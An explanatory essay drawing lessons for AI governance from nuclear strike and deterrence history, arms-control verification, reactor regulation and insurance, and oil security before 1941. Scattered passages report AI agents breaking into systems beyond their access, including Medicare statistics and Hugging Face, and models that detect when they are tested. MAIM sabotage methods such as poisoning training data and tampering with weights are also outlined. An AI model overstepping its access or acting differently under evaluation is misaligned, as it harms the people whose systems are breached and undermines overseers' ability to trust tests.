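Several states have used sabotage or air strikes to try to stop a rival from getting the bomb. On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had nearly finished building. The attack ended Iraq's best chance of producing plutonium, but Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to that purpose, and French technicians and inspectors would have been watching it. The secret programme that followed had produced no bomb by 1991, so supporters of the raid can say it delayed Iraq by ten years, but they can't show how much of that time Iraq would have needed without the raid.

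Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 better supports the use of force. Syria did not rebuild the reactor, which North Korea had helped build, and a civil war began there less than four years later.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was a subtler attack. It infected the controllers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. According to David Sanger's *Confront and Conceal* (2012), American officials thought the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), pointing out that Iran's output of enriched uranium grew over the same period.

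These attacks delayed the programmes they targeted, and how useful the delay was depended on what happened next. All of them hit countries that had no nuclear weapons, as did the strikes on Iran in 2025, and no nuclear state has bombed another's weapons programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

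### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a similar kind of deterrence already exists between the AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and it goes as follows:

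1. A government learns that a rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else.
2. The government sees either outcome as a threat to its survival, so it decides to stop the project.
3. It begins with spying and covert sabotage, for instance by corrupting training data or getting insiders to tamper with the weights. If that fails, it can openly hack the cooling or power supply of the data centres, then bomb them, and finally threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.
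4. The rival cannot prevent this. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost into several hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.
5. Each government expects its own project to meet the same fate, so neither makes a serious attempt.

The standoff requires only a shared understanding of the situation, not a treaty, but Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make it safer. They suggest agreeing not to fortify data centres, as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and building large ones far from cities. They also want governments to disclose which kinds of attack they would consider, and in what order. They see the standoff as a temporary arrangement that would give states a reason to accept inspections.

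Under MAIM, a government has to attack before any harm is done, based on a forecast, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an enemy has used its bombs, when nobody can doubt what has happened. This makes MAIM closer to the bombing of Osirak than to mutual assured destruction.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes that a government can tell when a rival is getting too close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold doubts this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), because spies can count chips and data centres but could miss an advance in methods that makes the same chips far more productive. Intelligence agencies have misjudged easier questions about nuclear weapons, such as when the Soviet Union would test its first bomb.

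A possible red line is the point at which AI systems do most AI research themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. But companies hand over research gradually, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a project had crossed the line. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line. It did in the Cold War, when neither superpower knew exactly what would start a nuclear war, and this uncertainty made both careful about using force. In AI, however, companies could cross the uncertain line through ordinary research that they have strong commercial reasons to continue.

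The proposal also depends on AI projects staying easy to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a regime like this may arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and had enough ability to sabotage them. Both conditions could change. Better security might shut out hackers and spies, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The same paper otherwise favours deterrence because it would slow both sides instead of speeding up a race.

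A successful attack might not achieve much, either. A developer can keep copies of its weights and code in many places, so bombing a data centre would destroy chips and delay the project but probably not end it. If Osirak and Stuxnet are any guide, the attacker would have to repeat the operation every year or two against a government that had become more determined and better protected. An attack could still be worthwhile if the attacker needed only a short delay, for example to finish negotiating an agreement.

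Keeping the conflict limited is the most doubtful part of the plan. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and Chinese leaders would have to run that risk over a prediction about software. American leaders considering a strike on China would face the same problem, so each side might reasonably conclude that the other was bluffing. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that bombing is probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks can sabotage training runs. These runs often go wrong by themselves, which would help disguise the sabotage.

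Deterrence requires the other side to know that an attack is likely, and an attack disguised as an accident does not show this. The disguise also means that genuine accidents can look like attacks. Once both governments expected sabotage, engineers who could not explain a failed training run would suspect a foreign enemy, and their government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

MAIM is therefore probably right that states would consider sabotage if they believed a rival was about to gain overwhelming power, but it is less convincing as an account of a stable peace. Whether the threat of sabotage would deter a rival from seeking that power depends on good information about the other side's projects. The superpowers eventually found that they got better information through agreements than through spying alone.

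### How the superpowers checked each other

The first arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union set limits on things that satellites could monitor. The 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Satellites could see launch silos because they are large and fixed. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement left warheads out. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew within the limits. Satellites did detect a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983. It violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the SALT I agreement on missile defences, and the Soviet government admitted the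 violation in 1989.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. For the first time, Soviet leaders accepted American inspectors at missile bases in the Soviet Union. At Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains, a factory that had made a banned missile continued to make a permitted one with a very similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the factory, watched its gate around the clock, and could X-ray large containers leaving it. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a factory in Utah.

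The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 dealt with long-range weapons, including their warheads. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers with their types and locations, updated it regularly, and let inspectors visit bases at short notice to check the list against what was there. Inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads in its nose. The hosts could cover the warheads first, so that inspectors learned the number without seeing the design.

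New START, which took effect in 2011, kept the main elements of this system. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, gave every missile and bomber its own identifying number and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

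President Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new and better treaty instead. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither side has the right to check the other's compliance, so both have gone back to relying on satellites and spies, as in 1972. Both also have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now. If either government began adding warheads, the other might not find out for some time.

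### The trade-off between transparency and security

Most rivals have never reached agreements like these. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough to show whether a state is cheating, but what it reveals may also help an enemy to attack. Their argument comes down to a simple condition:

an agreement is possible only if c ≤ s

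Arms control requires enough openness to expose cheating, but no more than a state can allow without endangering itself. Satellites made SALT possible by keeping the necessary openness low, since they could count silos without anyone entering a base. The covers on START warheads raised the amount of openness that states could allow, because hosts could admit inspectors and still protect their warhead designs.

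Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, on the great powers between the world wars and on the superpowers in the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military build-up in the past two centuries. Saddam Hussein worried that inspectors would learn how he protected himself, and newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security forces. Iran raised a similar objection to inspections after the 2025 strikes.

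In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies make the trade-off worse than others by looking at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to detect cheating, which raises c. When the technology is deeply built in, inspecting it also reveals much else about the country, which lowers s.

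AI is much harder to monitor than ballistic missile submarines, which are easy to recognise and have no commercial use. The same chips can be used to run a chatbot, train a new model or plan an air raid, and a large data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of customers as well as those of its owner. A government checking how its rival used the chips would therefore have to examine almost exactly the information that the rival most needed to hide.

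### Checking an AI agreement without revealing secrets

Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which reviews the systems for verifying non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest system that states had widely implemented had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems had missed secret nuclear sites. This record is encouraging but short, and it excludes any failures that nobody noticed. The United States made Russia's banned missile public in 2014, after the INF Treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, and the missile led to the treaty's end.

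Baker then considered rules on training AI models with large numbers of specialised chips, with compliance checked by mechanisms built into the chips. He compared each likely objection with something states had accepted in the nuclear case. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but by his rough calculations they need cost no more than nuclear inspections. He also noted that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. He therefore recommended starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried.

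Baker's comparison shows that states can accept such burdens, though they did so when both sides feared nuclear war. He says they are probably less willing to accept them for AI now. His case also depends on inspection methods that protect private data, and engineers still have to develop those methods.

Cryptography may provide some of these methods. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data. A developer might use them to show that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit, much as Russian officers could show that a missile carried three warheads without uncovering them. But such a proof covers only the computers it was run on, so it would not reveal a hidden data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance*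 (2025) lists the difficulty of proving that something has not happened among the main obstacles to checking compliance with an AI agreement.

One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* would put simple monitoring devices in data centres and send their records to a separate data centre that both sides had examined and trusted. Computers there would check the records without revealing their contents. According to the report, detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons have much poorer prospects and would face severe political resistance. A drone is small, secret and easy to reprogram, so an inspector who approved its software could not be sure that it would still be running the same software later that day.

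Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on how to verify claims about frontier AI. Shih, Song and colleagues proposed turning broad aims into specific, checkable claims in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026). They discuss three approaches that could support one another, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Audits and inspections would fit under oversight, cryptographic techniques under proof, and monitoring devices in data centres under infrastructure. They say the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing, and present the work as preparation for more capable systems. Soviet and American scientists did something similar in the 1980s, when they set up seismic instruments near each other's nuclear test sites before their governments had agreed to do so.

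### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started with something much simpler, a way to warn each other. They agreed to talk about AI during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. He did so the same week Trump publicly rejected international controls.

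After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and another dialogue in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. According to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

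The Cuban missile crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up the original hotline. In October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offering a way to end the crisis took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that specified the cable route, the equipment and the backup radio link, and the line opened that August. It carried typed messages, which gave translators time to be accurate, and operators at both ends tested it every hour.

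The AI channel is also meant to stop a misunderstanding from growing into a conflict, but it is much less detailed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* predicted that the November talks would take up most of these questions. It called for the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then to set deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report.

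A better model for that part of the work is a 1971 agreement in which the superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. AI incidents are harder to define than detonations and easier to keep quiet. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Had the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing could have taken it for an American attack. But a prompt warning would have required OpenAI to notice the problem and tell its own government first.

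A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", and the balloon affair supports their view. Routine exchanges about minor incidents would give officials practice before a serious one.

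It is unclear whether even the November talks took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that they still disagreed about international AI rules. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described how new American restrictions on AI chips had strained relations. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption beside the commentary still listed the talks as due that month, and neither government appears to have announced since then that they took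 place.

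## The safety regulation of nuclear power stations

National regulators are responsible for preventing accidents at nuclear power stations, while international safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In the United States, regulators had to oversee private companies that were using a new and poorly understood technology. Several proposals for regulating AI companies draw on how the regulators did this.

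### One agency to promote and police reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private American companies own reactors for the first time. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, also had to encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from its hazards.

The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, and the AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts reviewed its plans. At this stage the company only had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe. After building the plant, the company needed a licence to load fuel and start it up. The company bore the burden of proof at both steps, so the government could stop a reactor without showing that it was dangerous.

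The AEC's two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo, and the expert panel warned that there was too little information to be sure it would be safe. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that, while the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman told Congress he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved the permit three to one, and the AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

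Public opposition grew in the late 1960s, and in 1971 a court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to assess the environmental effects of each plant itself. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) found that construction permits took an average of 14 months before the ruling, 40 months for applications already under review when it came, and 33 months for later applications. Review times had begun to rise before the ruling, so the ruling was not the only cause of the delays.

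By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its promotion from its regulation, according to the *History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and in January 1975 the NRC took over safety and another agency took over energy research.

### Who pays for an accident

In the 1950s, private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor. No other American industry could get as much, but a serious accident could cost far more. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a large reactor in Illinois unless the government helped.

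Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, or more than $6 billion in today's money. Walker and Wellock call the $500 million figure rather arbitrary. Senator Clinton Anderson chose it because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check".

The act now works in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out:

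1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. A 5 per cent surcharge on those payments brings the total available to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to pay and where the money comes from.

The reactor's owner accepts liability for damage to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and gives up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Federal cover for large reactors ended in 1982, when the industry's own layers of cover already exceeded the original $560 million (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*).

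Supporters of the act say it guarantees prompt compensation. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents it could cause. No American accident has used up even the first layer. The damage from the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down, far exceeded $47.8 billion, which would be the American limit for a similar three-reactor accident. The Congressional Research Service cites damages to the public of more than $90 billion, and Arceneaux and colleagues give more than $200 billion, apparently counting the clean-up as well.

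### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators, confused by the control panel, reduced it to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

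Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. The NRC set up an office to study events at working reactors, demanded better training for operators and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, a presidential commission found that meeting the regulations was not enough. The utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

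INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, compare a plant with standards that often go beyond the law and give it an overall score. INPO keeps the score private so that people will speak frankly. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

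Companies accepted this mainly because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, a poll found that 78 per cent of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants, although the Soviet reactor was very different from American ones. Most utilities also had local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by sharing their methods with each other.

Poor reviews also have consequences. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes that INPO's findings affect insurance rates and that the utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. INPO can also bypass a plant's managers. In the late 1980s, after inspectors learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, INPO sent its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the top two executives lost their jobs.

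American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO probably deserves some of the credit, although shorter refuelling stops also helped. But both INPO and the NRC missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years, until workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Devanney, who writes in favour of cheaper nuclear power, objects that INPO is a monopoly with no reason to weigh safety against cost.

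New companies may be harder to recruit. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. A start-up that has never run a reactor has seen none of the benefits and may regard membership as more red tape.

### A safe technology that became expensive

Nuclear power has killed very few people relative to the electricity it produces. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with 2.8 for gas and 24.6 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary widely. Even if it reached 16,000, as Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected for Europe in 2006, the nuclear figure would rise to only about 0.2.

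Meanwhile, reactors became far more expensive to build. Walker and Wellock compare two New England plants. Yankee Rowe, which received its operating licence in 1960, cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, while Seabrook, licensed in 1990, cost more than $6 billion for 1,150. The cost per megawatt rose about 23-fold, or roughly fivefold after inflation. Seabrook was an extreme case because protests and legal disputes delayed it for years, but costs rose across the industry. In 1962 the AEC had predicted that nuclear plants might make up half of American generating capacity by 2000. Nuclear power now supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity. Its share of the world's electricity is about 9 per cent, down from a peak of roughly 17 per cent in the mid-1990s.

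This history can be read as showing that strict regulation kept reactors safe, and Benson offers some support for that reading. He found that a 1 per cent longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer reported safety incidents once the reactor was running, so a review twice as long would be associated with about a quarter fewer. The incidents were minor, and he says his methods cannot prove that the reviews caused the difference.

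The other reading is that regulators made nuclear power too expensive, when it would have saved lives. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. By Ritchie's figures, which rest largely on older European plants, generating that much from coal causes nearly 200 deaths a year, and regulators who delayed a reactor were not held accountable for those deaths.

Regulation was only part of the reason for the decline. High interest rates and lower forecasts of demand also led utilities to cancel plants. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72 per cent of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of these expenses came from responding to new safety rules, and some from poor management.

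The stronger criticism is that regulators kept changing the rules while companies were building. Permit applications pending at the time of the 1971 ruling took longer than later ones, and the AEC applied new emergency cooling standards to reactors that already had licences. By contrast, better training and shared experience after Three Mile Island seem to have made plants safer and more productive. The NRC now accepts that its rules are too rigid. In July 2026 it proposed a licensing overhaul that could save up to $1.86 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* (2026).

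### Licences and safety cases for AI

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Peter Welch said that nobody builds a reactor without a licence and that AI systems should also need a licence, issued after independent tests. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "a great analogy" (Kamel, 2024, *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*).

Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and their co-authors have proposed a similar burden of proof for AI developers, which they call affirmative safety. Hatz explains that developers would have to show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance.

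Reactor engineers can try to estimate the risk of an accident because they know a lot about how parts fail. They list the ways an accident could begin and multiply the chance of each by the chance that the safety systems then fail. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency pumps fail once in 1,000 attempts. That sequence would damage the core once in 10 million years. The engineers then add up the chances of all the sequences to get the total risk. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate the chance of core damage at 5 per cent over ten years. If that covers all American reactors, it is about one in 19,000 per reactor each year.

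Such estimates can still mislead. A famous 1975 study concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small, but critics said it had overlooked many routes to an accident. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. That accident began with a small fault that human error made worse, whereas engineers had expected a large broken pipe to be the most likely cause. AI developers know much less about how their systems fail. They would have to rely mainly on tests of behaviour, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

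### Insurance against an AI catastrophe

Trout proposes a version of the Price-Anderson Act for frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable for catastrophes its model caused, whether or not it had been careless. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it.

He gives several reasons for compulsory insurance. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of an enormous lawsuit does little to make it more careful. The most successful developers may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for it in advance. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks. Without competitors to undercut them, they would have good reason to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers do.

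Trout calls the nuclear scheme a success, but it has never had to pay for a major disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that insurers would have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident". Sharing the cost would also be harder for AI. After a reactor accident, dozens of other owners can usually contribute, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. Trout would leave the government to handle risks that are too large to insure.

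### Outside auditors and incident reports

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

These auditors will have less power than INPO unless someone acts on their findings. A bad INPO review can raise a utility's insurance costs, and the NRC can shut the plant down. AI companies also compete directly for customers, so they have more reason than the utilities had to hide their methods and less reason to help a rival improve. They would accept peer review more readily if they expected one company's accident to turn the public against all of them. So far, a failure at one company has been at least as likely to send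 its customers to a competitor as to hurt the whole industry.

The nuclear industry is also well ahead of AI developers on reporting. American reactor operators must notify the NRC of serious events within hours and usually send a written report within 60 days, giving the cause and their response, which the NRC publishes. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. California and the European Union require developers to report the most serious incidents to officials but do not require them to make the incidents public.

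OpenAI's cases are useful warnings, but they cannot show whether its agents are becoming safer or how safe they are compared with other companies' agents. Benson could compare reactors because they all had to report the same kinds of event. Hatz notes that one study she reviewed, by Ortega, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. It would be better still if all developers used the same list.

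### Known physics and a fixed site

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) finds that nuclear energy is the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It concedes that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison, partly because the weapons have clear physical constraints, and argues that focusing on civilian power stations avoids this problem. But power stations also have physical constraints, and safety regulators rely on them.

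Most serious reactor accidents involve overheated fuel, and engineers understand the physics well. A reactor also stays in one place, so officials can plan to evacuate the surrounding ten miles, and its design changes little over decades. An AI model can cause harm wherever someone uses it, and customers may connect it to tools that its developer has never seen. Reactors under review at the time of the 1971 ruling waited an average of 46 months for an operating licence, a delay that would outlast several generations of AI models.

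The two-step licence also relies on a reactor being unable to melt down before it has fuel. But AI models can do damage while their developers are still testing them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A licence for public release would come too late to prevent that, so a regulator would have to approve the developer's precautions before testing began.

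## Oil supply in war, from the Royal Navy to Japan in 1941

Governments mostly tried to stop nuclear technology from spreading, but their main fear with oil was running short. That fear began with warships. *A Farewell to King Coal* (2018) argues that Britain, Germany and the United States created the problem of oil security themselves when they began moving their fleets from coal to oil before the First World War.

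### The Royal Navy gives up coal

Britain had excellent coal and coaling stations all over the world, but loading coal was filthy, exhausting work that crews could hardly do at sea. Dahl (2001), in *Naval Innovation*, notes that a quarter of the fleet might be in harbour refuelling at any time.

Oil flowed through pipes and contained more energy than coal. According to figures in Brown (1997), *The Introduction of Oil Fuel*, oil held about 31 per cent more energy per pound than the best Welsh coal. Winston Churchill, who became the minister in charge of the navy in 1911, put the gain in range at 40 per cent. Brown compares two destroyers of similar power and designed range. The oil-burning *Defender* was 30 feet shorter than the coal-burning *Beagle* and carried 50 tons less fuel. It needed 24 men in the engine and boiler rooms instead of 58, and cost £83,000 instead of £106,000.

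The navy designed its first oil-only destroyers in 1905, but three years later it ordered 16 coal-burners, including the *Beagle*, because its depots did not hold enough oil. It took the decisive step to oil in 1912 with the Queen Elizabeth class of battleships. Naval planners wanted these ships to reach 25 knots, at least four more than battleships could then manage, so that they could outmanoeuvre the German fleet. Churchill concluded that only oil could provide enough power. Once built, the ships could not be converted to coal.

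Admiral John Fisher, who had pressed for oil for years, also warned that Germany was ahead in developing oil engines. Dahl found that Fisher's information was wrong, and Germany built no large surface warships that ran entirely on oil until after the war. As with the Manhattan Project, fear of a German lead sped up a programme that had little German competition.

The Royal Navy's oil consumption rose from 1,200 tons in 1902 to about 278,000 in 1912, according to Henry's *Petroleum, Politics, and Persuasion* (2021). Britain produced only a little oil, from Scottish shale. In July 1913 Churchill gave Parliament three rules for buying the rest: spread purchases over many regions, keep competing suppliers in business, and prefer sources under British influence on sea routes the navy could protect.

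### The British government buys an oil company

The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had the right to extract oil from most of Persia, now Iran. It struck oil in 1908, but its pipeline and refinery cost more than twice as much as expected, and by 1912 it was close to bankruptcy. Its chairman, Charles Greenway, told officials that without help he would have to merge with Royal Dutch Shell. He stressed that Shell was 60 per cent Dutch and that Germany could put pressure on the Netherlands. The Foreign Office was soon convinced and helped persuade the Admiralty, which ran the navy. The Treasury called the proposal "unbusinesslike", so Churchill sent experts to Persia, and they reported that the oilfield was valuable.

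The government and the company signed an agreement on 20 May 1914, with these terms:

- Price: the government paid £2.2 million. According to The Spectator (1914), £2 million of this bought ordinary shares. Another £199,000 went on debentures, which are loans to the company, and the last £1,000 on preference shares.
- Control: the government received about 51 per cent of the shares and appointed two directors with a power of veto.
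- Oil: the company would supply the navy with 6 million tons over 20 years, at a secret price linked to its profits.

The House of Commons approved the purchase by 254 votes to 18. Churchill's speech, in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), was mostly about money. He said the navy was paying more than twice as much for oil as it had a few years earlier, because two huge groups, Shell and the American company Standard Oil, dominated the market. With its own supplier, the navy could buy less from them whenever they charged too much. He planned to take less than half of the navy's oil from Persia. He also argued that the navy's contract would make Anglo-Persian far more valuable, so taxpayers should share the gain.

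Churchill said that wartime oil supply would depend on "prices, plus force". He relied on the fleet and a large reserve, and did not claim that the shares would guarantee oil. Events in 1917 supported him. German submarines sank so many tankers that British warships stayed in harbour as much as possible and destroyers had to keep to 20 knots. Owning wells in Persia could not solve that problem, and most of the Allies' oil came from the United States.

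The purchase worked better as a way to save money. An MP quoted in Hansard's *Oil Supplies* put the navy's wartime savings at £7.5 million, more than three times the price of the stake. But the purchase also drew Britain deeper into Persian politics. Controlling the company did not give the British government control of Iran, which nationalised the company's operations in 1951. Two years later, Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister responsible, Mohammad Mossadegh.

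Henry concludes that Greenway's commercial needs started the affair and that ministers later justified it on national security grounds. The navy did need oil, so the security argument was not false, but it came first from a company that needed rescuing.

### Japan and the American embargo

Japan produced less than a tenth of the oil it used. Financial History (2020) says it imported 80 per cent of the oil it needed from the United States in 1937. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) says 50 per cent of its crude came from the United States in the 1930s and another 25 per cent from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Either way, Japan relied on American oil to fight a war in China that the United States opposed. A programme to make liquid fuel from coal had done little to reduce this dependence.

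The American government tightened supplies to Japan in stages, starting with restrictions on exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal in July 1940. A year later Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of the Dutch oilfields, and on 25 July 1941 President Roosevelt ordered a freeze on Japanese assets in the United States. Japan now needed one licence to buy oil and another to release the money for it. A committee of officials that included Dean Acheson, who later oversaw the plan for international ownership of atomic energy, refused to release the money. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete cut-off. Britain and the Dutch authorities imposed similar measures, which closed off Japan's other main sources of oil.

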